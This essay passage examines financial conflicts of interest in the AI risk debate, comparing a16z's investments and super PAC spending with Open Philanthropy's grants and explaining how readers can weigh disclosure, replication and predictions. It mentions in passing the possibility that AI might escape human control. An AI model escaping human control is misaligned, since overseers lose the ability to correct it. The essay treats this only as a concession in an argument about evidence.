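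Johnston's article comes from The Midas Project, a critic of a16z, and surveys 18 of what it calls the firm's most notorious investments. Johnston says they aren't a full picture of the firm's portfolio. They are a poor guide to how a16z usually invests, but the selection doesn't affect the evidence that the firm invests in AI and spends money on AI politics.

The super PAC's $100 million alone is more than the roughly $66 million in traceable grants from Open Philanthropy to ARC, RAND, GovAI and SecureBio. A super PAC pays for election campaigns, while the grants mostly paid for research and training. But anyone who thinks $66 million could distort the debate about AI should be at least as suspicious of the larger sum.

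The critics' investments meet all of Bero and Grundy's criteria. The owners could sell them, stricter AI regulation would probably make many of them less valuable, and the owners' political spending spreads their views far beyond their own podcasts and essays. Cochrane's findings also apply more directly to investors than to a donor with a belief, because investors have products to sell. There are exceptions, such as a fund that owned companies selling protection against AI-driven hacking, which could profit from alarm.

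None of this shows that Sacks and Andreessen are wrong. Andreessen's question about what would falsify the fear of AI is just as good whatever he owns. His claim that an AI model won't come alive any more than a toaster will is a prediction, and readers should judge it by his reasons, without giving it extra weight because he is a successful technology investor.

The same arithmetic applies to a tester who is inclined to reassure people. Suppose this tester raises the alarm for only 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If the reader again starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, an all-clear lowers that only to 21%, but an alarm raises it to 77%. The critics' concessions therefore deserve more attention than their reassurances. Andreessen had no obvious financial reason to admit that AI will help terrorists, and Sacks had none to admit that it might escape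 human control.

Anthropic is a harder case because people disagree about whether it gains or loses from its warnings. The warnings deserve extra weight if they scare off customers and bring costly safeguards, but less if they attract investors or lead to rules that hurt its rivals, as Sacks has argued. Readers who can't tell which effect is stronger have no good basis for giving the warnings more or less weight, and would do better to look for evidence from someone else.

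### What can a reader check?

Disclosure is the easiest thing to check. A good report names its funders, says how much they gave, and mentions personal ties such as Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president. RAND's thanks to unnamed "supporters" in its study of biological attacks don't meet this standard. Bero and Grundy call disclosure only a first step, and warn that people may treat it as permission to do nothing more about the conflict. They advise researchers to refuse industry money if the sponsor would have any control over the design, conduct or publication of the work. Readers can check for the same kind of control in AI tests. Anthropic's power to redact METR's findings is a more direct form of control than a grant for general support.

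Replication is most convincing when it comes from outsiders who have a different funder and collect their own data, because a second group with the same donor and the same test may repeat the same mistake. Reading the results before the conclusions also helps, since Cochrane found that the two agreed less often in sponsored studies.

Predictions are useful if the forecaster states them in advance and says what would prove them wrong. Anthropic's 2023 forecast about biological misuse gave a date but no measurement, so people can still argue about whether it came true. Andreessen's prediction about the toaster gives neither. The largest laboratory trial did better because its analysis plan was registered in advance.

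Results that went against the funder are also a good sign, provided the funder had something to lose. A donor can point to one or two such studies and ignore many others, and Open Philanthropy picked the examples that Alexander Berger and his colleague gave in its defence. A full list of the studies it paid for, with each one's findings and whether it was published, would be much more convincing.
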